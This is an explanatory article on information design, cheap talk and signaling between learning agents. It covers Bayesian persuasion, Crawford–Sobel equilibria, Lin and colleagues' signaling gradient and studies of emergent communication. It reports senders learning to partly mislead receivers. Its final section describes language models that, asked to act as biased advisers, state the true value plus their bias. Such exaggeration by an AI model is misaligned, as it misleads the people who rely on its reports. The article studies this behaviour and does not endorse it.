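# Information design and strategic signaling among learning AI agents

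## Why would a self-interested agent's message be believed?

Information design is the part of economics that studies how one party can influence another by choosing what to reveal. A sender with private information chooses a message, and the receiver then takes an action that determines what both earn. The sender cannot pay or fine the receiver (a related theory, mechanism design, covers influence through payments), so it can only change what the receiver believes. A receiver that knows the sender has its own interests has good reason to discount the message.

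The sender and receiver can both be artificial agents that learn by reinforcement learning. Such an agent starts without a model of its environment. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation it can observe. A neural network usually computes the policy, and the network's adjustable numbers are the policy's parameters. A policy gradient estimates from sampled experience how the expected reward would change if each parameter changed slightly. The training algorithm moves the parameters a small step in the direction that raises the expected reward, then samples again, so actions that brought more reward than usual become more likely. A sender's actions are its messages. Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a sender and a receiver with conflicting rewards this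 way in *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The economic models come first because they describe the outcomes where such a pair could settle.

### Persuasion with commitment

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a sender can often gain by informing a receiver who reasons perfectly and knows what the sender wants. Both start from the same prior, the probability they attach to each possible state of the world. The sender picks a signaling scheme, a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state, and the receiver sees which scheme the sender picked. Chance then settles the state, and the scheme produces a message. This makes the strong assumption that the sender cannot depart from the scheme once it is chosen. The receiver uses Bayes's rule to turn the prior into a posterior, its revised probability for each state, and takes whatever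 action is best for itself. This model, called Bayesian persuasion, is the standard one in information design.

The strong assumption is that the sender commits to the scheme before it sees the state and cannot depart from it afterwards. The receiver knows how often the scheme produces each message in each state, much as a doctor knows a test's false-positive rate, so it can weigh a message accordingly without having to judge whether it is sincere.

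One result makes the model easy to work with. Whatever the sender can achieve with some scheme, Kamenica and Gentzkow proved, it can also achieve with a scheme whose messages simply recommend actions and whose recommendations the receiver always follows. The idea is that two messages leading to the same action can merge into one, and the receiver will still prefer that action after the merger. What remains is to say when a receiver would follow a recommendation. That condition is the obedience constraint:

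Σₛ P(s) · φ(a | s) · [u(s, a) − u(s, a′)] ≥ 0, for every recommended action a and every alternative a′

Here s is a state of the world, and Σₛ sums over all states. P(s) is the prior probability of the state, φ(a | s) is the probability that the scheme recommends action a in that state, and u(s, a) is the receiver's payoff from taking a in that state. The product P(s) · φ(a | s) is the probability that the state is s and the recommendation is a. Lin and colleagues show that dividing the inequality by the total probability of the recommendation turns these products into the receiver's posterior. The inequality therefore means that, after receiving the recommendation a, the receiver's expected payoff from a is at least as high as from any other action. The sender chooses the scheme that maximizes its own expected payoff while satisfying every such inequality. This problem is a linear program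 and is quick to solve.

### The recommendation letter

A professor writes recommendation letters for graduating students, and an employer reads them and decides whom to hire. One third of the students are strong and two thirds are weak. The professor knows which are which, but the employer knows only the proportions. The employer gets +1 for hiring a strong student, −1 for hiring a weak one and 0 for not hiring. The professor gets +1 for every hire, strong or weak.

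Without letters, hiring a student is worth 1/3 · 1 + 2/3 · (−1) = −1/3 to the employer on average, so the employer hires nobody and both sides get 0. If the professor reports every student's quality honestly, the employer hires only the strong third, and both sides get an average of 1/3 per student.

The professor can do better than honesty. Suppose the professor commits to recommending every strong student and also a share q of the weak ones. Putting this scheme into the obedience constraint for "hire" gives

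1/3 · 1 · (1 − 0) + 2/3 · q · (−1 − 0) ≥ 0

which holds as long as q is at most 1/2. (The constraint for "do not hire" holds whatever q is, since only weak students go without a recommendation.) The limit is one half because there are twice as many weak students as strong. Out of 300 students, 100 are strong and 200 are weak; if the professor recommends all the strong ones and half of the weak ones, the pile holds 100 of each, and an employer who hires the whole pile breaks even.

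| Share of weak students recommended | Chance that a recommended student is strong | Professor's payoff | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (full honesty) | 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 3/4 | 2/5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 (everyone) | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

If the professor recommends exactly half of the weak students, the employer is indifferent about hiring a recommended student, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Lin and colleagues avoid the tie by having the professor recommend a share of 1/2 − ε, where ε can be arbitrarily small. The payoffs are then 2/3 − 2ε/3 for the professor and 2ε/3 for the employer. No scheme can give the professor more than 2/3. The employer hires only when a student is at least as likely to be strong as weak, so at least half of all hires must be strong. Since only a third of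 the students are strong, at most two thirds can be hired.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example has the same structure. A judge believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. A fully informative investigation yields convictions in 30 percent of cases. A prosecutor who commits to an investigation that always incriminates the guilty, and incriminates three in seven of the innocent, gets convictions in 60 percent. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and still convicts, because an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to one half. Bayes's rule requires only that the judge's posteriors average to the prior, so the prosecutor can choose whichever distribution of posteriors produces the most convictions.

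Lin and colleagues call the professor's scheme a partial lie, but a recommendation from this professor could also be read as a true statement that the student has at least an even chance of being strong. Under either reading, the employer is right to believe the letters but gains almost nothing from them. The obedience constraint ensures that a receiver does not lose by listening, but it doesn't guarantee the receiver any particular share of the information's value. Under the professor's best scheme, nearly all of that value goes to the professor.

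### Taking commitment away

Kamenica and Gentzkow give several cases in which a sender can bind itself. American law obliges prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, medical journals require researchers to register trials before they enrol anyone, and schools fix grading policies in advance. They also show that a sender who cannot commit never gains more than one who can, so two thirds is the most any professor could achieve in the letter example.

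A professor who writes letters in private has no such constraint. Suppose the scheme requires the professor not to recommend a certain weak student. The professor already knows the student is weak, and gets a payoff of 1 for recommending the student and 0 for following the scheme. So the professor recommends this student, and then the next weak one. The employer can foresee this and stops trusting the letters.

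Without commitment the letters are cheap talk, meaning communication that costs nothing to send, that the receiver cannot verify and that no earlier promise constrains. The relevant solution is now an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own while the other's stays fixed, and the receiver interprets each message correctly given the sender's strategy. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) points out that in such an equilibrium the sender sends only messages that are best for it in the current state. A committed sender faces no such restriction, and in this example the restriction rules out the strategy that a committed sender would use.

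The professor's payoff depends only on whether the employer hires, so for strong and weak students alike the professor sends whichever letter is most likely to get the student hired. Every letter the professor uses must therefore have the same chance of success. If that chance were above zero, the employer would sometimes hire after each letter, which is only rational if the student is strong with probability at least 1/2 given that letter. But these probabilities must average to 1/3, the actual share of strong students, so they cannot all be at least 1/2. The chance is therefore zero, and no one is hired in any equilibrium. Both sides get 0, though honest letters would have given each of them 1/3.

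*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) attributes uninformative messages to senders whose preferences don't depend on the truth. In one example, a job applicant wants the demanding, better-paid job whatever her ability, so the employer learns nothing from her claim of high ability. If she would enjoy that job only if she were able, she would have no reason to lie, and what she said would fully reveal her ability, even though talk is free and unverifiable.

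Even in that friendly case there is a second equilibrium. If the employer ignores whatever the applicant says, she has no reason to choose one message over another, and if her messages are arbitrary, the employer is right to ignore them. This is the babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and have no effect, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin find it absurd as a prediction about people who share a language and whose interests agree, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. Agents that learn from reward alone have no usual meanings to start from. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) argues that if training such agents ends with an unused channel, it has correctly converged to one of the equilibria of their game. In the letter example, even a shared language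 would not help, because no equilibrium gives either side a higher payoff than babbling does.

### When interests partly agree

The professor's preferences don't depend on the truth at all. Many conflicts are milder, and researchers call a setting mixed-motive when the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the classic model of talk in such a setting. In its simplest version, the state ω is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The sender sees ω and sends a message, and the receiver then chooses a number a. The receiver loses (a − ω)², so its ideal action is ω. The sender loses (a − ω − b)², so its ideal action is higher, at ω + b. Both sides know b, which is called the bias.

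Exact reports cannot be credible here. If the receiver took them at face value, a sender with a bias of 0.12 who saw 0.50 would report 0.62. If the receiver learned to subtract 0.12, the sender would report 0.74. Vaguer messages may still be credible because, as Farrell and Rabin explain, a message can be meaningful without being precise. If the receiver recognises only a few broad claims, the smallest exaggeration available may be too large to benefit the sender.

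With b = 0.12 and two messages, "low" and "high", suppose the two sides first try to split the range at 0.50. The receiver answers "low" with 0.25 and "high" with 0.75, the middle of each half. A sender that sees 0.45 wants an action of 0.57, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so it says "high". So does every sender above 0.38. A receiver that notices this lowers its answers to 0.19 and 0.69, and then every sender above 0.32 says "high". The cutoff keeps falling, to 0.29 and then 0.275, by half as much each time, and settles at 0.26. The receiver then answers 0.13 or 0.63, and a sender that sees exactly 0.26 wants 0.38, halfway between the two. Every sender below the cutoff prefers the answer to "low" and every sender above it prefers the answer to "high", so no sender gains by lying.

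The sender cannot credibly use three messages when b = 0.12. At any boundary t the sender must be indifferent between the two neighbouring answers, so its ideal action t + b must lie midway between them. Since each answer is the middle of its interval, every interval must be longer than the one below it by 4b. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) sets out this recursion and uses the model to test the honesty of language models. Here the step is 0.48, so three intervals would need a total length of more than 0 + 0.48 + 0.96 = 1.44, but the whole range has length 1. If the sender tried to be more precise, its temptation to claim the next interval up would keep shrinking the lowest interval until it vanished.

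In general, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. A bias of 0.01 allows up to seven intervals, 0.04 allows four and 0.08 allows three, while at 0.25 or more only babbling is possible. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that, under standard assumptions, equilibrium messages reveal only which interval the state lies in. Under further assumptions, they showed that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixes a flaw in the original existence proof, and the theorem still holds.

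At b = 0.12, even the crude two-message language cuts the receiver's average loss from 0.083 under babbling to 0.035, and the sender's from 0.098 to 0.050. Full honesty would cut the sender's loss further, to 0.014, because the receiver's mistakes hurt the sender too. If this sender could commit in advance, it would therefore commit to telling the whole truth, whereas the professor would commit to recommending half of the weak students. Commitment makes the sender's messages credible in both cases, but how much truth they contain depends on the sender's payoffs. Kamenica and Gentzkow found that bringing the two sides' preferences closer together can reduce how much a committed sender reveals.

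## How does one learning agent learn to persuade another?

In the letter example, the employer's decision about one student has no effect on the next student. In most reinforcement learning environments, an action changes the situation the agents face afterwards. Lin and colleagues modeled signaling in such environments as a Markov signaling game and developed a method for training a sender in it.

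### The Markov signaling game

At each step the environment is in some state s. The sender observes all of it, while the receiver observes only a part, o. The sender draws a message σ from its signaling scheme φ(σ | s, o), and the receiver draws an action a from its policy π(a | o, σ). Each agent then gets its own reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The rewards and the new state depend on s and a, but not directly on the message. Both agents start with nearly random behaviour. The receiver has no memory, so it responds only to its current observation and message.

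This setting is harder than ordinary reinforcement learning because the sender's messages are part of the receiver's environment, and their meaning shifts slightly whenever the sender updates its scheme. A response that the receiver has just learned may then stop working. Researchers call this non-stationarity. Early in training, the sender's messages are also close to random, so the receiver learns to ignore them. The pair is then in the babbling equilibrium, which neither agent can leave unless the other also changes its behavior.

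### Earlier models and far-sighted receivers

Earlier work avoided much of this by assuming that the sender commits to a signaling scheme. *Sequential Information Design* (2022) introduced the Markov persuasion process, in which a sender faces a stream of myopic receivers, who care only about their immediate reward. In *Markov Persuasion Processes* (2024), Bacchiocchi, Stradi and colleagues dropped the assumption that the sender knows the receivers' rewards. They proved that a sender without this knowledge cannot be persuasive in every episode, because it must spend some episodes learning what receivers will accept. Their sender still commits publicly to a scheme at the start of each episode.

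A far-sighted receiver, which also weighs future rewards, is harder to persuade than a myopic one. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the sender offers full information in one state to draw the receiver towards another. The sender earns 6 with a myopic receiver, which moves on as intended, but only 4/3 with a far-sighted one, which keeps returning for more information. The paper also proves that even approximating the sender's best scheme against far-sighted receivers is NP-hard, so unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a good approximation in every such game.

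That result covers only schemes that depend on the current state or on a fixed number of past steps. *Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) showed that a sender does better if it also tracks a promise about the receiver's future reward. It also showed that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a scheme of this kind that is nearly obedient and at least as good for the sender as the best fully obedient one. Both results assume that the sender commits to its scheme.

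Lin and colleagues use a memoryless scheme and a receiver that maximizes its cumulative reward, which is the hard case. Their method doesn't contradict the hardness result, since it isn't guaranteed to find the best scheme. Their receiver also barely looks ahead. On the project's web page, they give the discount factor in their experiments as 0.1, so each step of delay divides a reward's weight by ten. They add that later tests with values up to 0.8 also went well.

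### The signaling gradient

To train the sender, Lin and colleagues derive a formula for how its expected return (its total discounted reward) changes with the parameters η of its scheme:

∇V ∝ E[ W(s, a) · ( ∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ) ) ]

All gradients are with respect to η, and W(s, a) is the sender's expected return after the receiver takes action a in state s. The term with φ is the usual policy gradient, and makes messages more likely if they precede actions that are good for the sender. The term with π captures how the sender's parameters affect the receiver's choice of action. The proof follows the standard one for policy gradients. It writes the return as a sum over states, messages and actions, differentiates the product φ · π, and repeats this for each later step.

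Lin and colleagues argue that a sender which treats messages as ordinary actions loses the term with π, and that its gradient is therefore biased, or wrong on average. A small example is enough to test this. Suppose an employer with a fixed policy hires with probability 0.8 after message 1 and 0.1 after message 0, and the professor sends 1 for a weak student with probability q. The professor's expected payoff from a weak student is 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q), which rises at a rate of 0.7 as q increases. The ordinary policy gradient gives

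q · 0.8 · (1/q) + (1 − q) · 0.1 · (−1/(1 − q)) = 0.7

which is exactly right. The employer's behaviour enters through the payoff that follows each message, and the extra term is zero, because the chance of a hire after a given message doesn't depend on the professor's parameters.

This holds in general. *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs* (Schulman, Heess and colleagues, 2015) proved that if a parameter influences an outcome only through a sampled variable, the gradient contains no term for the outcome's probability given that variable. *Credit Assignment Techniques in Stochastic Computation Graphs* (2019) sets the gradient of a sampling operation to zero, with the same effect. So when the receiver is fixed and messages are sampled, the ordinary policy gradient is unbiased over one step or many.

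The extra term can be nonzero when the message is not a plain sample. Lin and colleagues use Gumbel-Softmax, which replaces a random choice among discrete messages with a smooth function of their probabilities and some random noise. A small change in η then changes the message itself, which changes the probability of each action through the receiver's network. But the same influence can be measured through either the message's probability or its value, and each accounts for the whole effect, apart from the error that the smoothing introduces. Adding the two mostly makes the training step larger. It could still help in practice, since Schulman and colleagues note that estimates based on probabilities tend to be noisier, and that the noise grows with the number of sampled variables.

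The receiver's own learning is another reason for the term to be nonzero. If the professor recommends more weak students today, the employer will trust the letters less after its next update, and the ordinary policy gradient misses this effect. Garrido-Merchán shows that an agent moving first needs such a term in its gradient, and that methods such as LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) approximate it by differentiating through one step of the other agent's learning. Lin and colleagues write out the term in an appendix but leave its effect for future work, so the method they tested doesn't account for lost trust either.

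### Constraining the sender

In the standard theory a message recommends an action. Lin and colleagues argue that this suits learning agents badly, because the receiver can only follow the recommendation or ignore it, and a learning sender will sometimes recommend something bad. They let the sender describe the state instead, with more messages than there are actions. Several messages can then lead to similar behaviour, which leaves more room for error. For such messages they replace the obedience constraint with an extended one:

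C(σ, σ′) = Σₛ d(s) · φ(σ | s, o) · Σₐ [π(a | o, σ) − π(a | o, σ′)] · W′(s, a) ≥ 0, for all messages σ and σ′

Here d(s) is how often the agents visit state s, and W′(s, a) is the receiver's expected return. The inequality means that when the sender sends σ, the receiver does at least as well with its usual response to σ as it would with its response to σ′. Lin and colleagues prove that the sender's best achievable return is the same under this constraint as under the original one.

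They enforce the constraint with a penalty. Each update moves the sender's parameters towards a higher return for the sender and, wherever C is negative, towards a higher C. The researchers fix in advance a weight λ that sets how strongly the update favors raising C. They also tried adjusting λ during training, but fixed weights worked better.

In the letter example, suppose the professor sends 1 for every strong student and for a share q of the weak ones, and the employer is more likely to hire after a 1 than after a 0, by a margin m. Then C(1, 0) = m(1 − 2q)/3, which is negative once q passes 1/2. Raising q increases the professor's expected reward at a rate of 2m/3, and beyond 1/2 it also increases the penalty at a rate of 2λm/3. Under the ordinary policy gradient, any λ above 1 therefore stops the professor at q = 1/2, the best scheme for a committed sender, even if the employer would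 have kept hiring beyond that point. If the employer ignores the messages, m is zero and so are both rates. The penalty therefore cannot get a pair out of babbling, though it may prevent them from starting.

### Results on recommendation letters

Lin and colleagues first tested five training methods on the letter game, with two possible messages, 0 and 1. They ran each method at least 15 times from different random starting points (seeds) and included failed runs in the results. One of the five was DIAL (differentiable inter-agent learning), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2016. In DIAL, the receiver passes gradients from its value estimate back to the sender's network. The payoffs in the table are the theoretical values for each outcome.

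| Method | What the sender's training maximizes | Outcome | Payoffs (sender, receiver) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | Its own reward | Babbling | 0, 0 |
| Signaling gradient | Its own reward | Babbling | 0, 0 |
| Policy gradient with constraint | Its own reward minus the penalty | Sender's optimum | about 2/3, about 0 |
| Signaling gradient with constraint | Its own reward minus the penalty | Sender's optimum | about 2/3, about 0 |
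| DIAL | The receiver's reward | Honesty | 1/3, 1/3 |

The constraint accounts for the entire gap between babbling and the sender's optimum, and the signaling gradient makes no difference here. Lin and colleagues expected the two gradients to perform alike, since one student's case doesn't affect the next. The honest outcome under DIAL isn't evidence that a self-interested sender will learn honesty, because a DIAL sender doesn't use its own reward. The experiment also doesn't test the case for a larger set of messages, because it has only two messages and two actions.

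The meaning of the messages varied with the random seed. In some runs the professor sent 1 for strong students, and in others it sent 0. The rewards favour neither code, and each employer learned the code used by the professor it trained with.

Because of this, Lin and colleagues measure honesty as |φ(1 | strong) − φ(1 | weak)|, the difference between how often the professor sends 1 for strong students and for weak ones. The measure is 0 for babbling, 1 for full disclosure (whichever message means "strong"), and 1/2 for the sender's optimum. It captures how strongly messages depend on quality, but it doesn't determine how much the employer gains from them. A professor who sends 1 for three quarters of the strong students and one quarter of the weak ones also scores 1/2, but an employer who hires on a 1 then earns 1/12 per student, compared with 0 under the sender's optimum.

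Lin and colleagues then varied λ and a second setting, ε, which is the minimum that the values of C, taken together over all pairs of messages, must exceed. ε is meant to give the receiver a clearer benefit from listening. Honesty rose with both settings and levelled off once λ passed about 3.75 or ε passed about 0.15, where they describe the sender as very honest. The researchers' choice of penalty therefore largely determined how honest the sender was in this experiment. With a weaker penalty, the sender kept more of the value of its information for itself.

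### Results on a map

The second experiment, Reaching Goals, takes place on a 3×3 or 5×5 grid with one red and one green apple. Only the receiver can move, one square at a time. It earns a reward for reaching the green apple, while the sender earns one when the receiver reaches the red apple. The receiver sees its own position but neither apple. The sender sees everything and sends messages in the form of a grid. A new apple appears at random whenever the receiver collects one, and an episode lasts 50 steps. At every step, each agent also receives a penalty that depends on the receiver's distance from that agent's apple, so a detour to the red apple usually lowers the receiver's total reward. The agents' interests conflict more on the larger map, where the two apples are less likely to be close together.

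Lin and colleagues suggest one scheme that could work, in which the sender directs the receiver to the red apple most of the time but lets it collect the green one when that is close by. The receiver then does better than it would by wandering, so it learns to follow the sender's directions.

In this task the signaling gradient improved performance considerably, and Lin and colleagues call it essential for communication over many steps. This is hard to reconcile with the claim about bias, because the ordinary policy gradient is also unbiased here if the receiver is fixed. Another possible explanation is lower noise. A grid-shaped message can take far more values than a single bit, and a gradient that passes through the receiver's network may be much less noisy than one based only on message probabilities. The experiments don't distinguish this explanation from the one Lin and colleagues prefer,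 that the signaling gradient reduces non-stationarity by taking the receiver's policy into account.

The sender earned the most when the receiver saw nothing on the 3×3 map, less when the receiver saw its own position, and least when it also saw the green apple. A receiver that can already find its own apple has little reason to follow the sender's directions to another one.

### Whether commitment is gone

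Lin and colleagues say their method removes the commitment assumption. Their sender announces nothing, so the receiver has to learn from its own rewards how useful the messages are. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) instead trained agents on the same letter game with explicit commitment.

But the penalty largely substitutes for the commitment in the economic model. Under the game's own rewards, the professor would still gain by recommending one more weak student. It refrains because the researchers added a penalty to its objective, with a weight it cannot change. Without the penalty, the same repeated training ended in babbling. Lin and colleagues call the sender's optimum an equilibrium, but without commitment it is not one under the letter game's original rewards.

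They drop commitment because they argue that repeated interaction can replace it. In economics, a sender that meets many receivers may keep to its scheme to protect its reputation, and they see training as a simulation of such a long relationship. For this to work, though, the sender would have to weigh an extra hire now against lost trust later. The receiver loses trust by learning, and their gradient leaves out that effect.

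Training the sender also requires access to the receiver, because the penalty uses the receiver's policy and an estimate of its returns, and the sender's gradient passes through the receiver's network. Lin and colleagues reply that researchers commonly train agents together in a simulator, where this information is available, and then let them act separately. They treat the receiver in training as a stand-in and expect the trained sender to persuade any rational, self-interested agent. This is doubtful because the codes are arbitrary. An employer that learned to read 1 as "strong" would misread a professor from a run with the opposite code. A new employer could learn the code by trial and error if the professor's network stayed fixed, but then the professor could no longer change its scheme. Garrido-Merchán lists such frozen weights as a form of credible commitment.

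Lin and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one sender with one receiver. They describe a version with several receivers but ran no experiments on it, and they leave competition between senders for later work. They warn that the sender's optimum puts the receiver at a disadvantage and may not be good for the two agents together.

A more far-sighted employer might refuse to hire anyone for a while, even when the letters are worth following, to push the professor towards more honesty. The memoryless receiver in these experiments cannot plan such a boycott, and Lin and colleagues suggest making future receivers aware of the sender's updates. *Learning to Design Information* (Li and Lin, 2025) studies a related problem, in which a long-lived receiver may act against its immediate interest to mislead a sender that is trying to learn its beliefs. The sender waits before using what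 it observes, so a receiver that discounts the future gains little from misleading it. The sender also announces its signaling scheme in every period, which restores commitment.

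## When do self-interested agents tell each other the truth?

Without the penalty that Lin and colleagues added, their professor and employer agents ended up babbling. The letter game has no better equilibrium, so this result is a poor guide to how agents behave when their interests partly agree. Several groups have trained such agents without commitment or any added means of enforcing honesty, and the early results were discouraging.

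### Selfish negotiators

Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each agent knew what the items were worth to itself but not to the other. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree within a limit of four to ten turns, both got nothing. In one version, neither agent could see the other's proposals, and they could exchange only strings of arbitrary symbols, a form of cheap talk.

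Selfish agents, each trained on its own reward, did not benefit from communicating with symbols. They earned 75 percent of the highest possible joint reward with the symbols and 77 percent without communication. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards reached 99 percent with the symbols. Cao and colleagues took this as evidence that language needs cooperation to emerge. But the reward-sharing agents reached 95 percent without communicating, so most of their advantage came from the shared reward and only a little from communication. The researchers also suspected that selfish agents would do better if they remembered earlier games, because they could then punish liars.

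Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, reran the experiment and found a different obstacle. In their version, the agent that moved first took nearly everything, whether or not the agents could send the symbols. To find out why, they replaced the symbols with a simpler channel, in which each agent chose which parts of its actual proposal to reveal. The second mover revealed much of its proposal. The first mover hid everything, which was in its interest because agents that saw each other's proposals split the items almost evenly.

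The researchers then changed how a game ends, so that an agent had to repeat the other's last proposal exactly to accept it. Both agents now did badly without communication and earned more once they had the symbols, even though they were still selfish and had no memory of earlier games. Communication had not emerged in the original game because one agent was better off without it.

### Communication and manipulation

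Noukhovitch and colleagues also built a game in which they could set the conflict of interest precisely. The sender sees its target, a random point on a circle, and sends one symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The receiver then chooses a point. The receiver's target, which it cannot see, lies b degrees further round the circle, and each agent's loss is the angle between the chosen point and its own target. At b = 0° the agents want the same thing, and at b = 180° whatever one gains the other loses. If the messages carry no information, each agent's average loss is 90°.

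The experiment tested seven values of the bias b and kept the best of 100 training settings for each. The two agents beat the 90° baseline when the bias was small, but information transfer became chaotic and negligible at about 120°. These best-case results show that selfish agents can learn to communicate, but not how often they will.

They conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, since the two agents' combined loss rose steadily with b. Part of that rise is geometric, because no answer can be close to both targets and the combined loss is never below b, however informative the message. The breakdown at 120° is better evidence, because full information would still have brought the combined loss down from 180° to 120°.

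A low combined loss can also hide a one-sided result. Letting the sender send any number instead of a symbol improved the combined loss, but at biases of 120° and 150° the receiver found its own target almost exactly, while the sender lost more than the 90° it would have lost without communication. Noukhovitch and colleagues call an exchange communication only when both agents do better than they would without messages, and manipulation when one gains at the other's expense. Here the receiver exploited the sender, probably because the sender had learned badly, since a technical change to how its network set the noise in its messages made the losses much more even. If both agents must benefit, the letters of Lin and colleagues' constrained professor barely count as communication, because the employer gains almost nothing from them.

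### Two learners reach an equilibrium

Unlike the circle game, the Crawford–Sobel game has known equilibria to compare the agents with. Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, had two learning agents play it. They used six states, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias. Both agents used a simple form of Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table estimating the payoff of each action in each situation. After every round, it moves the relevant entry towards the payoff it just received. It usually picks the action with the highest entry but sometimes explores by trying another. Both agents learned at the same rate, and their exploration faded to zero.

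Most runs ended in an equilibrium, and the messages became less informative as the bias grew. Above a bias of 0.3, babbling is the only equilibrium in this version of the game. Between 0.1 and 0.3, the agents reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative one. Below 0.1, full honesty is an equilibrium because the smallest possible lie shifts the report by 0.2, which is more than the sender wants, but the agents were fully honest only when the bias was close to zero. Longer exploration brought them closer to the best equilibrium.

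Both agents usually did better than under babbling. The exception was when Condorelli and Furlan made low states more likely than high ones. The receiver then did worse than it would have by ignoring the messages, while the sender did better. This is manipulation in Noukhovitch and colleagues' sense. Condorelli and Furlan have no convincing explanation for it, but suspect it happens because the receiver sometimes has several equally good actions.

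### A code that never settles

Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, reached a different conclusion about the same game. Their sender is also a Q-learner, but their receiver always knows the sender's current policy and plays the best response to it, without trying to influence what the sender learns. They prove that their theoretical results also hold for a receiver that learns, provided it learns faster than the sender.

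Babbling does not last in this setting when the sender and receiver have no conflict of interest. Suppose the sender, by chance, uses one message slightly more often in state 0.2 than in other states. The receiver immediately shifts its response to that message slightly towards 0.2. This gives the sender a higher reward in state 0.2, so it uses the message there more often, and the receiver's response shifts further. In the main version, with 21 states, Calvano and colleagues prove that if the sender settles on a policy, the pair gets at least 98 percent of the gain from full information over babbling. This guarantee approaches 100 percent as the number of states grows. In their simulations, every run settled, and the worst one achieved exactly 98 percent.

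None of these runs reached full honesty, though, because the sender explores by sending random messages, which makes its reports less reliable. Suppose an otherwise honest sender picks a random message one time in five. The receiver cannot tell which messages are random, so its best answer to a report of x is 0.8x + 0.2 · 0.5, which is closer to the middle of the range than x is. If the sender sees 0.10 and reports it, the receiver answers 0.18. If the sender reports 0 instead, the receiver answers 0.10, which is what both agents want. The sender therefore learns to exaggerate towards the nearer end of the range, and several states near each end come to share a message. The sender explores very little by the end of training, but it can keep the habits it formed early on. When exploration was reduced very slowly, the sender nearly always lost these habits and became fully honest.

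Calvano and colleagues prove that learning never settles when the sender wants higher answers than the receiver does, unless the bias is too small to matter on the grid of states. An equilibrium with a few intervals needs only a few messages, and the sender uses the spare ones only when it explores. It is then equally likely to send them in any state, so the receiver learns nothing about the state from them and answers 0.5. In the two-message equilibrium for a bias of 0.12, the receiver answers 0.13 or 0.63. A sender that sees a state of 0.38 wants an answer of 0.50, so it starts to use a spare message, and the equilibrium breaks down.

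In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender ended up in a cycle. The highest states shared one or more fixed messages. Below them, the sender in each state learned to send the message of a slightly higher state, because the receiver's answer to it was closer to what the sender wanted. The receiver then lowered its answer to that message, so the sender in the higher state switched to a message from further up. The message previously sent in the lowest state fell out of use, and the receiver began to answer it with 0.5. That answer suited the sender in states just below the middle, so it started using the message there, and the cycle continued.

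In this cycle, the sender keeps trying to exaggerate, but the receiver adjusts before the sender can benefit for long. At any moment, most of the lower states are still easy to tell apart. On average, both agents received higher payoffs than they would in the most informative Crawford–Sobel equilibrium. Reducing exploration more slowly helped when the agents' interests agreed, but here it lowered the sender's payoff.

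Differences in the receivers' learning speed and in how they treat unused messages could explain why Condorelli and Furlan's agents settled and Calvano and colleagues' did not. A receiver that learns no faster than the sender often responds to an outdated code, so it is less able to keep up with a rotating one. Calvano and colleagues expect that a receiver slower than the sender would make communication less informative, and might even reduce it to babbling. Their receiver always answers unused messages with 0.5, which gives the sender a reason to use them. Condorelli and Furlan's receiver answers with whatever its table contained when exploration died out, and they report that these answers gave the sender no reason to use the spare messages. Exploration also fades to zero in Condorelli and Furlan's study but never quite stops in Calvano and colleagues', so we cannot tell from this comparison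 which difference matters most.

Noukhovitch and colleagues' agents also generally kept changing their policies. Their receiver learned from exact gradients and their sender from noisier estimates, which may have given the receiver a similar speed advantage.

### Language models as advisers

Unlike agents trained this way, language models start with a shared language. Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested eight of them as senders in the Crawford–Sobel game. They gave each model the state, the bias and both sides' payoffs, and asked for a single message. Some prompts were neutral, others stressed the model's own payoff, and others stressed honesty. The receiver was a statistical procedure that was fitted to other messages from the same model and then estimated the state from each message. Including later extensions, the study covers 39,569 calls.

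The table compares the models' messages with the most informative equilibrium. The information score runs from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The averages leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which broke the required format too often.

| Bias | Intervals in the equilibrium | Information in the equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
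| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed far more than the theory predicts, but their messages were usually not literally true. They tended to state the true number plus their bias. A receiver that believed the stated number would do exactly what the sender wanted. The receiver in this study had learned to subtract the bias, so the exaggeration gained the models nothing. Stressing payoff instead of honesty barely changed how much they revealed.

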